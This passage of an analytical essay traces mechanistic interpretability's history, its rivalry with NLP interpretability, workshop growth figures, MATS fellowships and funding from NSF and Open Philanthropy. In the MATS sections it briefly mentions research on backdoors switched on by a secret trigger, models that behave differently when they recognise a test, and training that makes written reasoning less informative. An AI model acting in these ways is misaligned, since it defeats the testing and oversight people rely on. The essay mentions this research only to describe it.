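Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic", two concerning the research and two concerning the community. Whether a study counts as mechanistic can depend on which use is meant. An example is a study in which university linguists train a probe to detect grammatical number in a layer but don't test whether the model uses that information.

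| Use of "mechanistic interpretability" | What it covers | Does the linguists' probe count? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model | No |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the mechanistic interpretability community | No |
| Broad cultural | Any research on AI interpretability, especially of language models | Yes |

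The narrow technical use is closest to the term's original meaning. It excludes tests of only inputs and outputs, as well as studies that only correlate activations with properties of the text. Some researchers want a stricter definition that would require a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads would not meet that definition because they explain only part of the path.

In the narrow cultural sense, Saphra and Wiegreffe apply "mechanistic" to papers whose lead authors entered the field through the mechanistic interpretability or AI safety community. They illustrate the resulting confusion with a popular 2022 guide in which Nanda wrote that the field "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste. Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to a paper on editing facts in language models, but classed that paper as non-mechanistic.

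Saphra and Wiegreffe had both worked on NLP interpretability before, and much of their evidence about the dispute consists of social media posts, so their history is partly a participant's account. They are fairly generous to the newcomers, though, and credit them with making interpretability popular.

### Did the newcomers rediscover known work?

The complaints became public once the circuits community began submitting papers to academic conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, a co-founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that a paper on controlling language models through their representations had ignored about five years of relevant research. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that the neglected work included direct precedents and improved baselines. Another researcher joked that people were reinventing probing again.

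The complaint seems most clearly justified for activation patching, at least as a matter of credit. Nanda traced the technique to 2022 in his guide, but Saphra and Wiegreffe show that two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. One of them, Geiger, Richardson and Potts, published at BlackboxNLP.

The answer is more mixed for SAEs. Saphra and Wiegreffe call sparse encoding a longstanding interest of NLP researchers and cite seven papers. One of these, by Panigrahi and colleagues in 2019, is about sparse, interpretable word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent single words. Like SAE research, it aims for a representation with a few readable entries. Others are about sparse attention or sparse interventions, which have little in common with SAEs besides the word "sparse".

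A closer precedent is a 2021 study by Yun and colleagues, who applied sparse dictionary learning to the residual stream of a language model, taking all its layers together. The basic idea of decomposing a language model's activations into a sparse dictionary was therefore not new in 2023, and Huben and colleagues cite the study and describe their own approach as similar. But the earlier method isn't among the four alternatives in their main comparison of interpretability scores, so that comparison doesn't show how much their version improved on it.

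According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, the newcomers replied that their detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. Work by Huben and colleagues gives this claim some support. Besides producing readable features, they patched them on the indirect-object task and found that they could move the model's predictions towards a target with fewer changes than a standard decomposition required. They also traced which earlier features caused a later one to activate. The other argument for this work is its scale. Bricken's team trained on billions of activations, and within a year the same approach had produced dictionaries with millions of features for a commercial model.

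Neither argument rebuts the charge that the newcomers neglected earlier work. A group can greatly extend a method and still waste effort because it hasn't read about the method's known failures. On the evidence here, the newcomers contributed by combining existing techniques into a programme for reverse-engineering whole models, and by pursuing it at a larger scale than earlier researchers had attempted. The claim that they invented the basic techniques is much weaker.

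### Newcomers with other aims

Many NLP researchers nevertheless adopted the newcomers' term, "mechanistic interpretability". Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this mostly to incentives. Students wanted to work on mechanistic interpretability and needed advisers, while funders needed people to give grants to. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, observed in 2024 that the topic was the one that most excited people who had not yet started a PhD. Using the term also signalled that a researcher was following the new discussion.

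People could use the label without sharing the newcomers' reasons for doing the research. In 2024 Nanda welcomed its use by many people who did not seem to identify with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with ties to much of the AI safety community. Research interests also still differed. NLP researchers were more likely to draw on linguistics, for example, and the newcomers still preferred machine-learning conferences to ACL ones. But some researchers collaborated across the two groups. Belinkov co-wrote the paper on sparse feature circuits, and Geiger worked with Nanda and others on the study of misleading patches.

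Kowalska and Kwaśnicka write that AI safety was the common goal of both communities, citing "Mechanistic?". But Saphra and Wiegreffe, who wrote that paper, connect the concern about catastrophic risk specifically with the newcomers. The motives they ascribe to both groups are social responsibility, curiosity and a wish to improve their tools. Some NLP researchers surely cared about safety too, and neither paper surveyed them. Still, the history gives no reason to assume that a typical academic who joined after 2023 ever shared the safety goals of the people at Anthropic or Conjecture.

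This matters for any claim that the field has drifted from its original purpose. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 80 of whom work on it mainly for safety reasons. If another 300 join, 60 of them for the same reasons, the share motivated by safety falls from 80% to 35%, even though their number rises from 80 to 140. If 50 of the original 80 then leave for other kinds of safety work, the share drops to about 26%. Nobody has changed their goals at either step. Saphra and Wiegreffe thought such departures possible because members of the safety community were already questioning the value of mechanistic interpretability.

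Relabelling can have the same effect. If an NLP group that has published probing studies since 2017 starts to call them mechanistic, the number of mechanistic papers without a safety goal will rise even though the group's work hasn't changed.

Finding out whether researchers changed their aims would require following the same people over time, and their papers would be imperfect evidence. Olah's 2020 essay presented circuits as natural science, but in a later talk he judged the field by its impact on safety. His priorities may have changed, or he may only have been addressing a different audience.

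## How much has the field grown since 2023?

Submissions to the field's main workshop rose from about 140 in 2024 to about 800 in 2026, if the reported figures are right. That is a 5.7-fold increase, compared with a 2.6-fold increase in submissions to ICML, the conference that hosted the workshop in both years. Looser entry rules and a wider definition of the subject probably explain part of the difference. The count starts in 2024 because the first academic workshop under the name "mechanistic interpretability" took place that July.

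### Three workshops in two years

ICML hosted that workshop in Vienna. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference of similar standing, hosted another in December 2025, and ICML hosted it again in Seoul in July 2026. Dashes in the table mark missing figures.

| Workshop | Submissions | Accepted | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML, 27 July 2024 | over 140 | 93 | – |
| NeurIPS, 7 December 2025 | – | – | over 600 |
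| ICML, 11 July 2026 | about 800 | under 200 | – |

The number of accepted papers in 2024 comes from the workshop's own page at ICML (2024). The attendance figure of over 600 people at NeurIPS also comes from organisers, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, who mention it in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their abstract for the 2026 event. The 2026 figures are much less reliable because both are round numbers taken from an aggregator site's account of an organiser's post. The 2024 submission count is a rounded minimum.

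Even by rough numbers, the workshop became far more selective, accepting up to two-thirds of submissions in 2024 and fewer than a quarter in 2026. The number of accepted papers grew by a factor of 2.2 at most, which is less than ICML's growth. Submissions are the better measure of how much work people are doing, since a one-day workshop has room for a limited number of posters.

### Did interpretability outgrow machine learning?

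Machine learning as a whole was booming over the same two years, so the workshop's growth should be compared with that of ICML's main track. MyHuiban's *Conference Information*, a listing site, gives 9,473 submissions and 2,609 acceptances for the main track in 2024. These figures fit the official fact sheet, which lists over 2,600 accepted papers and an acceptance rate of 27.5% (ICML, 2024). The 2026 fact sheet lists 24,661 submissions, about 2.6 times as many as in 2024 (ICML, 2026). Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026) gives a slightly lower total of 23,918, which would be 2.5 times as many.

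| | 2024 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML main-track submissions | 9,473 | 24,661 | 2.6 times |
| ICML main-track acceptances | 2,609 | 6,552 | 2.5 times |
| ICML attendance, in person and online | 9,095 | 22,789 | 2.5 times |
| Interpretability workshop submissions | over 140 | about 800 | about 5.7 times |
| Interpretability workshop acceptances | 93 | under 200 | under 2.2 times |

The workshop received about one submission for every 68 to ICML's main track in 2024, and about one for every 31 in 2026. If both workshop counts are roughly right, interest in mechanistic interpretability grew about twice as fast as ICML did.

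Most of ICML's growth came in the second year. MyHuiban lists 12,107 submissions for 2025, so the total doubled between 2025 and 2026. Competition to run a workshop also rose. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, Neu and Paquette (2026) report 247 proposals, up from about 150 a year earlier. They found about 70 good enough to run but had space for only 44, one of which was Mechanistic Interpretability. ICML had 30 workshops in 2024 and, according to ICML (2025), 33 the following year.

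Interpretability was not the most fashionable subject, though. Neu and Paquette, who chaired the selection, counted at least 60 proposals with some variation of "agentic AI" in the title, and they don't mention interpretability among the topics that stood out. The accepted programme wasn't exceptionally large either. Hugging Face's *icml 2026* (2026), a dataset David Bellamy compiled from the conference website, has 4,943 entries, including some invited talks, from 43 workshops, or about 115 each. "Under 200" papers could mean nearly 200, which would be well above that average, but it could also mean 150.

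### Looser rules and a wider subject

In 2024 the organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop refused any paper that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already published or accepted. They dropped this restriction for 2026 and invited work at any stage, including papers already accepted for ICML's main track (*Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026). Heidelberg announced its ICML acceptance on 30 April and the workshop's deadline was 8 May, so researchers with an accepted paper on the subject had about a week to submit it to the workshop too, with almost no extra effort.

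The rule change probably accounts for only part of the growth. If the old rule would have excluded 200 of the 800 submissions in 2026, the comparable total would be 600, and the growth 4.3-fold. To bring the growth down to ICML's 2.6-fold, the old rule would need to have excluded about 435 submissions, equivalent to one in 15 of the papers in ICML's main track that year. This is possible, since some could have come from other conferences, but it seems unlikely.

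The 2024 and 2026 workshops both allowed papers still under review elsewhere, so that rule can't explain the difference. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at NeurIPS also allowed them. This group isn't alone in admitting papers already accepted elsewhere. Actionable Interpretability (2025), a separate workshop at ICML, had a special track for them.

The organisers' descriptions of the subject also became broader. In 2024 they described mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering a neural network's algorithms into mechanisms that people can understand. The call for the NeurIPS workshop covered any paper that helps researchers use a network's internal states to understand it, and promised an "expansive view" of what would count. In 2026, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno described the field as "the study of how neural networks function". In terms of Saphra and Wiegreffe's four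 uses of the term, these descriptions moved from the narrow technical use towards the broad one, or even past it.

It is hard to judge how much this affected submissions. The 2024 call already allowed any work whose authors could convincingly argue that it would advance the field, including software, tutorials and negative results. A probing study could have qualified under that clause. But a researcher deciding where to send a paper may read only the first paragraph of a call, and by 2026 that paragraph excluded very little.

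### A regional series and two other workshops

The New England Mechanistic Interpretability (NEMI) workshop, which universities around Boston have run every year since 2024, provides evidence about the field's growth that doesn't depend on the relayed post. The programme of NEMI (2024) lists keynotes, a handful of shorter talks and 21 posters. Boston University's *BU Hosts The 3rd New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026) reports over 100 submissions and nearly 300 attendees for the 2026 event.

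The number of posters at NEMI may be close to the number of submissions. The organisers of NEMI (2025) planned to give some submissions a talk and the rest a poster, and they left only three days between the deadline and their decisions, which is hardly enough for strict review. If the same was true in the other years, the number of contributions grew about fourfold between 2024 and 2026. That is similar to the ICML workshop's growth, adjusted for the rule change. However, NEMI covers only one region, and some of the increase must come from people hearing about a new event.

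The emphasis of the NEMI programme also changed a little. One of the two panels in 2024 was about how mechanistic interpretability could help keep AI safe. The 2026 panel discussed what interpretability could do for the natural sciences, and NEMI (2026) had added "interp for science" to its list of topics. Safety was still on the programme, as Boston University also mentions talks on making AI safer and on monitoring the reasoning of language models. Two panels are only weak evidence that anyone's goals changed.

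BlackboxNLP, the NLP researchers' older workshop, received 99 submissions in 2025, its eighth year. The newcomers' workshop received more than that in its first year. BlackboxNLP accepted 26 abstracts and the 28 full papers listed in its *Accepted Papers*. The two workshops' subjects now overlap a good deal. For instance, one of those 28 papers presents CE-Bench, a benchmark for SAEs.

Researchers who work on images also held a workshop in June 2025 at CVPR, a major computer-vision conference, with room for about 30 posters. The proceedings, CVF's *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* (2025), include a paper on controlling how an image generator produces medical images. The paper's title mentions neither circuits nor sparse autoencoders.

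Adding these numbers together could count the same paper more than once. The ICML workshop is non-archival, meaning that a paper there doesn't count as published and its authors can submit it again elsewhere. In 2024 the workshop also explicitly permitted papers from other non-archival events. A student could present one paper at NEMI in August, at the NeurIPS workshop in December and at a main conference the following summer, and the total would include it three times.

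### Where the academics work

Universities had a large part in the workshops from the start. Five of the seven organisers of the 2024 workshop at ICML had university posts or were doctoral students: Fazl Barez at Oxford, Mor Geva at Tel Aviv, Lawrence Chan and Kayo Yin at Berkeley, and Max Tegmark at MIT. Geva was also a visiting researcher at Google. The other two were Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Atticus Geiger of the Pr(Ai)²R Group. The organisers complained in their introduction that industry and academia were still pursuing separate threads of work, each with its own notation and terms.

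The best view of individual universities comes from the NEMI poster list of 2024, because it names each presenter's institution.

| Institution | Posters at NEMI 2024 |
|---|---|
| Harvard | 9 |
| MIT | 3 |
| Northeastern | 3 |
| Technion | 2 |
| Brown, UMass Amherst, University of Southern California, NTT Research | 1 each |

The Boston workshop shows that several universities in one region already had students working on the subject by 2024. It isn't a guide to how groups rank worldwide, because a workshop in Boston naturally attracts people from Boston. The organisers' names give some idea of who leads the work there. The senior committee in 2025 was David Bau of Northeastern, Jacob Andreas of MIT, Hima Lakkaraju of Harvard and Najoung Kim of Boston University. The 2026 committee was Aaron Mueller, Mark Crovella and Naomi Saphra of Boston University and Tamar Rott Shaham of MIT.

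Active groups exist well beyond New England, including Arora and colleagues at Stanford. At the 2026 workshop, BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, had a paper on predicting what reasoning models will do in order to steer them better (BIFOLD, 2026). Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak at Heidelberg propose a common matrix decomposition as a fast way to interpret transformers, in a paper that ICML placed in the top 2.2% of submissions.

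Academics who had complained about the newcomers were by now taking part in their events. Belinkov sat on a panel at NEMI in 2024. Saphra was a panellist at the 2024 ICML workshop, and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe helped organise the one at NeurIPS (NeurIPS, 2025). The two communities no longer meet only separately, though this doesn't settle the argument about credit.

Not all of these people study SAEs or circuits. Only three of the 21 NEMI posters from 2024 mention sparse autoencoders, circuits or patching in their titles. Some posters may use these methods without naming them in their titles, so three is a minimum. Others are about the toxicity of language models in different languages, or artificial agents that learn to track smells. The accepted work at NEMI (2025) was similarly mixed and included studies of image generators. Counting everyone at a mechanistic interpretability workshop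 would therefore overstate how many researchers work on SAEs or circuits.

### Why databases miss most of it

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka counted publications on mechanistic interpretability in Web of Science, a commercial database of journals and conference proceedings. They found 3 for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. The one-day ICML workshop in July 2024 accepted four times as many papers as they found for that whole year.

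The main reason is where this research appears. Non-archival workshops produce no proceedings for databases to index, and much of the early work on SAEs appeared only on Anthropic's website or the Alignment Forum. Papers that do reach a conference often get there late, as Huben and colleagues' preprint did.

Search results also depend on the terms researchers use. A search for "mechanistic interpretability" will miss a study of SAE features described only as interpretability, while probing studies relabelled as mechanistic interpretability will inflate the count.

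The database figures still indicate growth, rising nearly eightfold from three items in 2022 to 23 two years later. But the starting number is so small that the ratio means little. With two items in 2022, the increase would have been 11.5-fold, and with four, less than sixfold.

Counting papers in the main tracks of the big conferences would avoid some of these problems. A conference accepts each paper only once, after full peer review, and its rules change less from year to year than a workshop's do. For 2026, the Hugging Face collection includes keywords for 6,341 of ICML's main-track papers. But it is hard to decide which papers belong to the field. *Towards Spectroscopy*, a 2026 ICML poster by Gordon, Murfet and colleagues, infers a language model's internal structure from how the model responds to small changes in its data. That fits the broad technical meaning of "mechanistic interpretability",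 but a search for "interpretability" in titles would miss it, though it would find the Heidelberg paper.

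## What part did safety fellowships play?

A safety fellowship pays junior researchers to work on a project with an experienced mentor for a few months, usually outside a university. The main one for this subject is MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, now Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security). Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, trains researchers at MATS.

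### From application to paper

In *MATS mentor selection*, Filan and Kidd describe a "chain of trust" in which advisers choose mentors, mentors choose scholars, and scholars often choose the projects. For the winter of 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 scholars, but MATS expected only 80 places. Twelve advisers rated the applicants. MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, plus some between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied.

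Getting into MATS has become harder. The programme accepted 15% of 429 applicants in the winter of 2023–24, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Drew, Kidd and Vaughan, 2024). Rates for individual mentors ranged from 2.6% to 33%. By the summer of 2026, about 2,200 people were applying for roughly 120 places, enough for just over 5% of them, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's own application data.

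Nanda runs a separate process, which he described in 2025 in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*. Applicants spend 12 to 20 hours on an interpretability problem they choose and send him a write-up. About 32 are then paid to take a five-week online course, which ends with two weeks of research in pairs. The best eight or so go on to work in Berkeley for 12 weeks, where each pair writes a paper and meets him for an hour and a half a week. Trainees on an earlier version of the course read "Toy Models of Superposition", "Towards Monosemanticity" and the paper on the indirect-object circuit. The process is a quick way into the field, and Nanda says that five of his eight scholars in the summer of 2025 arrived with minimal interpretability experience.

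The main phase of MATS lasted ten weeks in the winter of 2023–24, and scholars received $4,800 a month. MATS had cut their pay from $40 an hour to $30 after many former scholars said they would have come for less, and the saving paid for about 18 more places. For the summer of 2026, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* listed pay of $15,000 for 12 weeks, a $12,000 computing budget, housing and meals.

Ten weeks is a short time to write a conference paper, so most scholars apply for an extension. In 2024, 36 of 50 applicants got one, and MATS expected them to turn their projects into publications. By the autumn of 2026, *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* promised that over 80% of fellows would receive another 6 to 12 months. Nanda says all his recent scholars have published their main project at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML.

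Other programmes recruit from the same pool. Constellation, an office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, ran its Astra Fellowship and a visiting researchers' programme during the same winter and adopted the same $30 rate. When MATS asked its scholars what they would otherwise have been doing, one named the Astra Fellowship or, failing that, "my PhD research". Courses also prepare people for this work, such as ARENA, which trains engineers for AI safety research. Nanda's reading pack for applicants includes ARENA tutorials.

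### Three SAE papers from one cohort

The work MATS lists under its summer 2024 cohort includes three papers on SAEs. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, by Patrick Leask and Bart Bussmann with Nanda, proposes a training method that fixes the average number of active features but lets the number vary between inputs. *Interpretability as Compression*, by Kola Ayonrinde and Michael Pearce with Lee Sharkey, by then a regular MATS mentor, evaluates an SAE by how concisely it describes activations. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, by Adam Karvonen and Can Rager with Samuel Marks and Nanda, turns a test from Marks's work on sparse feature circuits into an automatic score for SAEs.

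The three abstracts present a better training method, a theoretical framework and a set of metrics. None of them mentions AI risk, deception or any safety goal, although the work came out of a programme meant to reduce catastrophic risk.

Other interpretability work from that cohort reads much the same way. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and Jacob Drori helped reverse-engineer small networks trained on a problem in abstract algebra, and Maximilian Li worked with a team that studied how a network plans its moves in the puzzle game Sokoban. Some of the cohort's papers on other subjects state the danger openly. One constructs a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on, and questions whether testing before release could ever find it.

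Two of these fellows were in the programme again a year later. MATS (2025) lists Karvonen in the summer 2025 cohort with a project on training models to report on their own internal states. Drori was studying how training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Both had moved from interpretability to other safety questions, though two people are too few to establish a trend.

Arthur Conmy, the first author of the ACDC paper on automated circuit discovery, had published on the subject before he became one of Nanda's scholars. He later led an applied interpretability team under Nanda at Google DeepMind, and the MATS page *Arthur Conmy* now lists his employer as Anthropic. He has also become a mentor, and his group tests interpretability techniques on safety problems and compares them with simpler baselines. Another scholar, from the summer 2024 cohort, co-founded Decode Research,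 which builds interpretability tools.

### Interpretability's share of the places

In early 2024 interpretability dominated MATS. It was the subject of 52% of the scholars' final talks, and mechanistic interpretability alone accounted for 37%. Drew and colleagues thought this was too much and said they would shift places towards evaluations, oversight and control. (Control means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to.)

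| Cohort | Scholars | Interpretability's share | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 52% | Final talks |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 16% | Scholars with a poster in the interpretability track |
| Programme running in January 2026 | – | about 26% | Estimate by the co-director |

MATS made at least part of its cut to interpretability in the winter of 2024–25. Filan and Kidd report that interpretability researchers who applied to be mentors that winter were less likely than other applicants to be accepted. MATS describes the rebalancing as deliberate. The interpretability mentors who were accepted had more scholars each, which partly offset the cut.

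The summer 2025 figure comes from the names on the posters, 16 of which appear in the interpretability track. It probably slightly undercounts interpretability in the broad sense, because a few posters in other tracks also relied on model internals. One in the evaluations track used probes and steering to study how a model represents itself. Ryan Kidd gave the 26% estimate in a podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, without saying exactly what he was counting.

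Interpretability's share was well below its 2024 level in both 2025 and early 2026, but the numbers don't show a steady decline. If anything, the share recovered somewhat after the summer of 2025. There is also little sign that people had lost interest. In 2024 Drew and colleagues still described applicants and mentors as strongly interested in mechanistic interpretability, and they cut its share because they wanted a different mix.

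Interpretability's share will be harder to track after early 2026 because MATS replaced its subject tracks with broader ones for that summer. The interpretability groups are now in a track called "Empirical" with several other kinds of work.

SAEs seem to have lost more ground than interpretability as a whole. Only one of the 11 interpretability posters in the summer of 2025 was about them, and it used them to analyse text datasets. Other posters covered extracting secrets a model had been trained to keep, or stopping a model from behaving differently when it recognises a test. That year Nanda told applicants he had become fairly pessimistic about ambitious interpretability, meaning the complete reverse-engineering of a model. He still called SAEs useful but warned that people easily waste effort on them where a simpler method would do.

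### What the programme's own figures show

Nearly all the figures on what became of the fellows come from MATS or people connected with it. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* claims over 150 papers and says that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security. MATS later claimed more than 215 publications on its website and said that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni were working in the field. Neither source gives separate figures for interpretability.

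Nanda reports that in about three years he mentored 50 junior researchers and supervised more than 30 MATS papers, and he also counts 15 papers at top conferences. He says seven of his former scholars now do interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two lead teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. He was advertising for applicants when he wrote this, so he had reason to pick the best outcomes, but the counts are specific enough to check.

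"Publication" here includes forum posts. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a survey of early cohorts, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, most commonly as a post on LessWrong, an online forum. Recent cohorts have also had less time to publish. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, another unsigned analysis, found at least one publication for 62% of the people whose latest cohort was the summer of 2024, but only 14% for the cohort that had finished most recently, a gap it attributes mainly to time.

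The employment figures need even more caution. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, based on a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer. Its table lists 94% of one recent group of 18 at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier labs, the companies building the most advanced models. Even if a lab's safety team counts as both, it is hard to believe that all 18 worked at frontier labs. The accompanying text gives a lower range for safety organisations, "50–80%+", so the table probably contains an error or uses a very loose definition.

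A job in the field can also be far from the programme's aims. In a follow-up to the same survey of early cohorts, three former scholars chose "working/interning on AI capabilities" to describe their current work. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* notes that two of them were at Anthropic, working at least partly on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities.

### Did the fellows bring safety goals with them?

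Fellowships tried to spread safety goals through academia. Halfway through the winter of 2023–24, MATS required every scholar to submit a research plan that named the danger motivating the project and explained how the work would reduce it. These two parts carried 60 of the 100 marks, and former scholars marked the plans. The median plan scored 76 overall. MATS could consider the marks when awarding extensions.

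Mentors also had considerable influence over topics. In the survey from that winter, the most common arrangement was for the mentor to shape the scholar's project, while some mentors assigned a topic or offered a list. Nanda publishes such a list for applicants. He says he is open to anything that shows research skill but will be more excited by work that matches his interests, which gives applicants competing for eight places a strong reason to propose such work. The posters from 2025 suggest that his scholars' projects followed when his interests moved from reverse-engineering towards practical uses.

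But most of these people already cared about safety. MATS told prospective applicants it wanted people motivated to pursue a career in reducing catastrophic risk. Of the scholars it accepted that winter, 24% said they would otherwise have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said they would have done it with one. Kidd has defended the programme's emphasis on "acceleration over conversion", meaning it mainly helps committed people become productive sooner. The fellowships seem to have brought more safety-minded researchers into academic venues, and sooner. This evidence doesn't show that they changed the minds of many academics who had other goals.

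The fellows also needed papers. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, over 60% of scholars named their publication record as an obstacle to a safety career, more than named any other obstacle. The 2026 selection analysis recommends that MATS keep scoring applicants on their publications, alongside a score for how well their reasons for doing the work fit its mission. A scholar therefore has to satisfy conference reviewers as well as a safety mentor. Reviewers can compare a new SAE training method with older ones on standard measures, but it is much harder to assess the claim that the method will someday help catch a deceptive model. That may be one reason the three abstracts from 2024 don't mention safety. The fellows may also have taken the motive for granted, or discussed it later in the paper.

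Many fellows were studying for a degree (48% in the winter of 2023–24), which gave the programme a more direct route into universities. Some presumably took their projects and contacts back to their departments, but the surveys don't show how many stayed in academic research or kept working on safety there.

### Academic or safety-funded?

Fellowships also make it hard to say how much of the boom was academic. A doctoral student might spend ten weeks at MATS on a stipend from a safety charity, write a paper with a mentor at Google DeepMind, list only the university as an affiliation and present the paper at NeurIPS. The paper would be academic by affiliation and venue, but funded by the safety charity. If the university also paid for the months of revision afterwards, both would have funded the work.

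The people are as hard to sort as the papers. Jacob Steinhardt is an assistant professor at Berkeley and a MATS mentor. He is also chief executive of Transluce, the nonprofit that worked with Stanford on neuron circuits. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a long agenda for the field published in an academic journal, includes authors from MIT, Harvard, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several safety nonprofits and MATS itself. One of the MIT authors, Stephen Casper, had been a MATS mentor the year before.

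Any rule for counting this work will misclassify some of it. Counting by university affiliation leaves out Huben and colleagues, who published at ICLR but listed no university. Counting by venue includes them, but also includes almost everything company laboratories submit to conferences. Searching abstracts for safety language would class the three 2024 SAE papers as general machine learning, although a safety programme had supported the people who wrote them.

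Acknowledgements help because they often name a fellowship or grant, but they rarely show how much of the work it paid for. A better count would record each paper's affiliation, venue, funding and stated purpose separately, and allow the categories to overlap. Many papers would then count as both academic and safety-funded, so a rise in academic papers would not automatically look like a decline in safety-funded ones.

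## Who paid for the academic work?

Philanthropists worried about dangerous AI paid for part of the academic research, but one of the largest awards came from a government agency with much broader aims. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared computing service directed by David Bau. NDIF lets researchers study the internal activity of models too large for their own machines. Northeastern reported the grant in May 2024 in *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence*. According to HigherGov, which compiles federal award records, NSF first committed $1,609,400 and later raised this to $6,191,643, so it seems to be releasing the money in stages.

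NSF wanted "a transparent experimental platform that reveals the systems' internal computations", which it said academia lacked. It expected the platform to benefit medicine, neuroscience, linguistics and the humanities, and asked the project to train graduate students. The programme's director at NSF also said the service would help researchers explore what makes language models "safe and secure". But safety was one expected benefit among many, and a project didn't need a safety goal to qualify.

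### Sending an experiment to a hosted model

The biggest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each. A high-end graphics processor (GPU) holds 80 gigabytes, so a university group would need at least 11 of them just to load the model.

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues argue in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) that this barrier was holding research back. They examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%. Much stronger models were already available to download. The researchers were making the case for their own service, and they suggest only that infrastructure may be part of the reason people studied weaker models.

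Researchers use the service through NNsight, a free software library that extends PyTorch, the standard toolkit for neural networks. In one of the group's examples, a small Llama model continues the unfinished sentence "The truth is the". It would normally continue with "truth", but setting three neurons in one layer to 10 at the last word makes it continue with something like "lie". To run such an experiment remotely, a researcher follows these steps.

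1. The researcher downloads an outline of the model, without its parameters.
2. In ordinary Python code, they specify which activations to read or overwrite and which results to keep. NNsight doesn't run these lines straight away. It records them as an "intervention graph", a list of operations and the points where they connect to the model.
3. Adding the setting `remote=True` makes NNsight send this graph to NDIF.
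4. NDIF runs the sentence through a copy of the model that is already loaded, and carries out the researcher's operations at the chosen points.
5. The researcher gets back only the results they asked to keep.

The last step saves a lot of traffic. In activation patching, for example, NDIF can compute the logit difference and return a single number, so the activations never have to cross the internet. The one restriction on the graph is that an edit can't depend on an activation the model computes later.

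Many people can use the same loaded model at once, because each person's edits apply only to their own run. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, Anthropic's internal system, which needs a separate copy of the model for each user. They also timed activation patching on the indirect-object task in models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Running the experiment remotely added a roughly constant delay, so it was faster only for models with at least 3 billion parameters. It saved more time in setup, because larger models take longer to load on one's own machines.

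NDIF can't give researchers access to the internals of models such as Claude or GPT-4, because their owners keep the parameters secret. The group says companies could offer the same kind of access without releasing the parameters, and encourages them to do so.

### The service in 2026

The service is now open and free. It runs on Delta, a publicly funded computing cluster at the University of Illinois. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, users need a US affiliation or a US collaborator, but anyone can run NNsight on their own hardware. People who don't write code can run experiments in Workbench, a web app.

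NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists models including the 405-billion-parameter Llama, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and an image generator, FLUX.1-Schnell. Users can also deploy other models on demand, including checkpoints saved partway through training. NDIF claims over 100 universities and labs and over 1,000 research citations. Neither figure is a count of users, and a paper can cite a tool without using it.

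The library and the server software were also still being changed in May 2026, according to Good First Issue's *ndif-team repositories*, a listing of open-source projects.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was paying academics to do this kind of research before the first workshop in 2024. In April 2022 it awarded $14,459,002 to projects that could "help us understand and make progress on AI alignment", the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* names Bau among 24 recipients, most of them at universities. Some of the others worked on quite different problems, such as getting better human feedback, and the document doesn't break down the total by recipient.

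Bau's group received more in the next two years. Open Philanthropy gave it $562,128 in November 2022 for research on interpreting language models. In September 2023 it gave $116,072, listed as *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, for a postdoctoral position for Samuel Marks, first author of the paper on sparse feature circuits. The largest grant, $1,095,017 over two years, is listed as *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research 2024*. The three grants total about $1.77 million, on top of an unknown share of the other 2022 money.

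Open Philanthropy gave Harvard $1 million over two years for work led by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas. It described the subject as "interpretability, controllability, and safety", particularly whether language models form internal models of the user and of themselves.

All of these grants came from a programme on potential risks from advanced AI, but their stated purposes left researchers a good deal of freedom. A grant to study how language models work can pay for a paper that never mentions risk, even if concern about risk was the funder's only reason for making the grant.

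### Funders become more demanding

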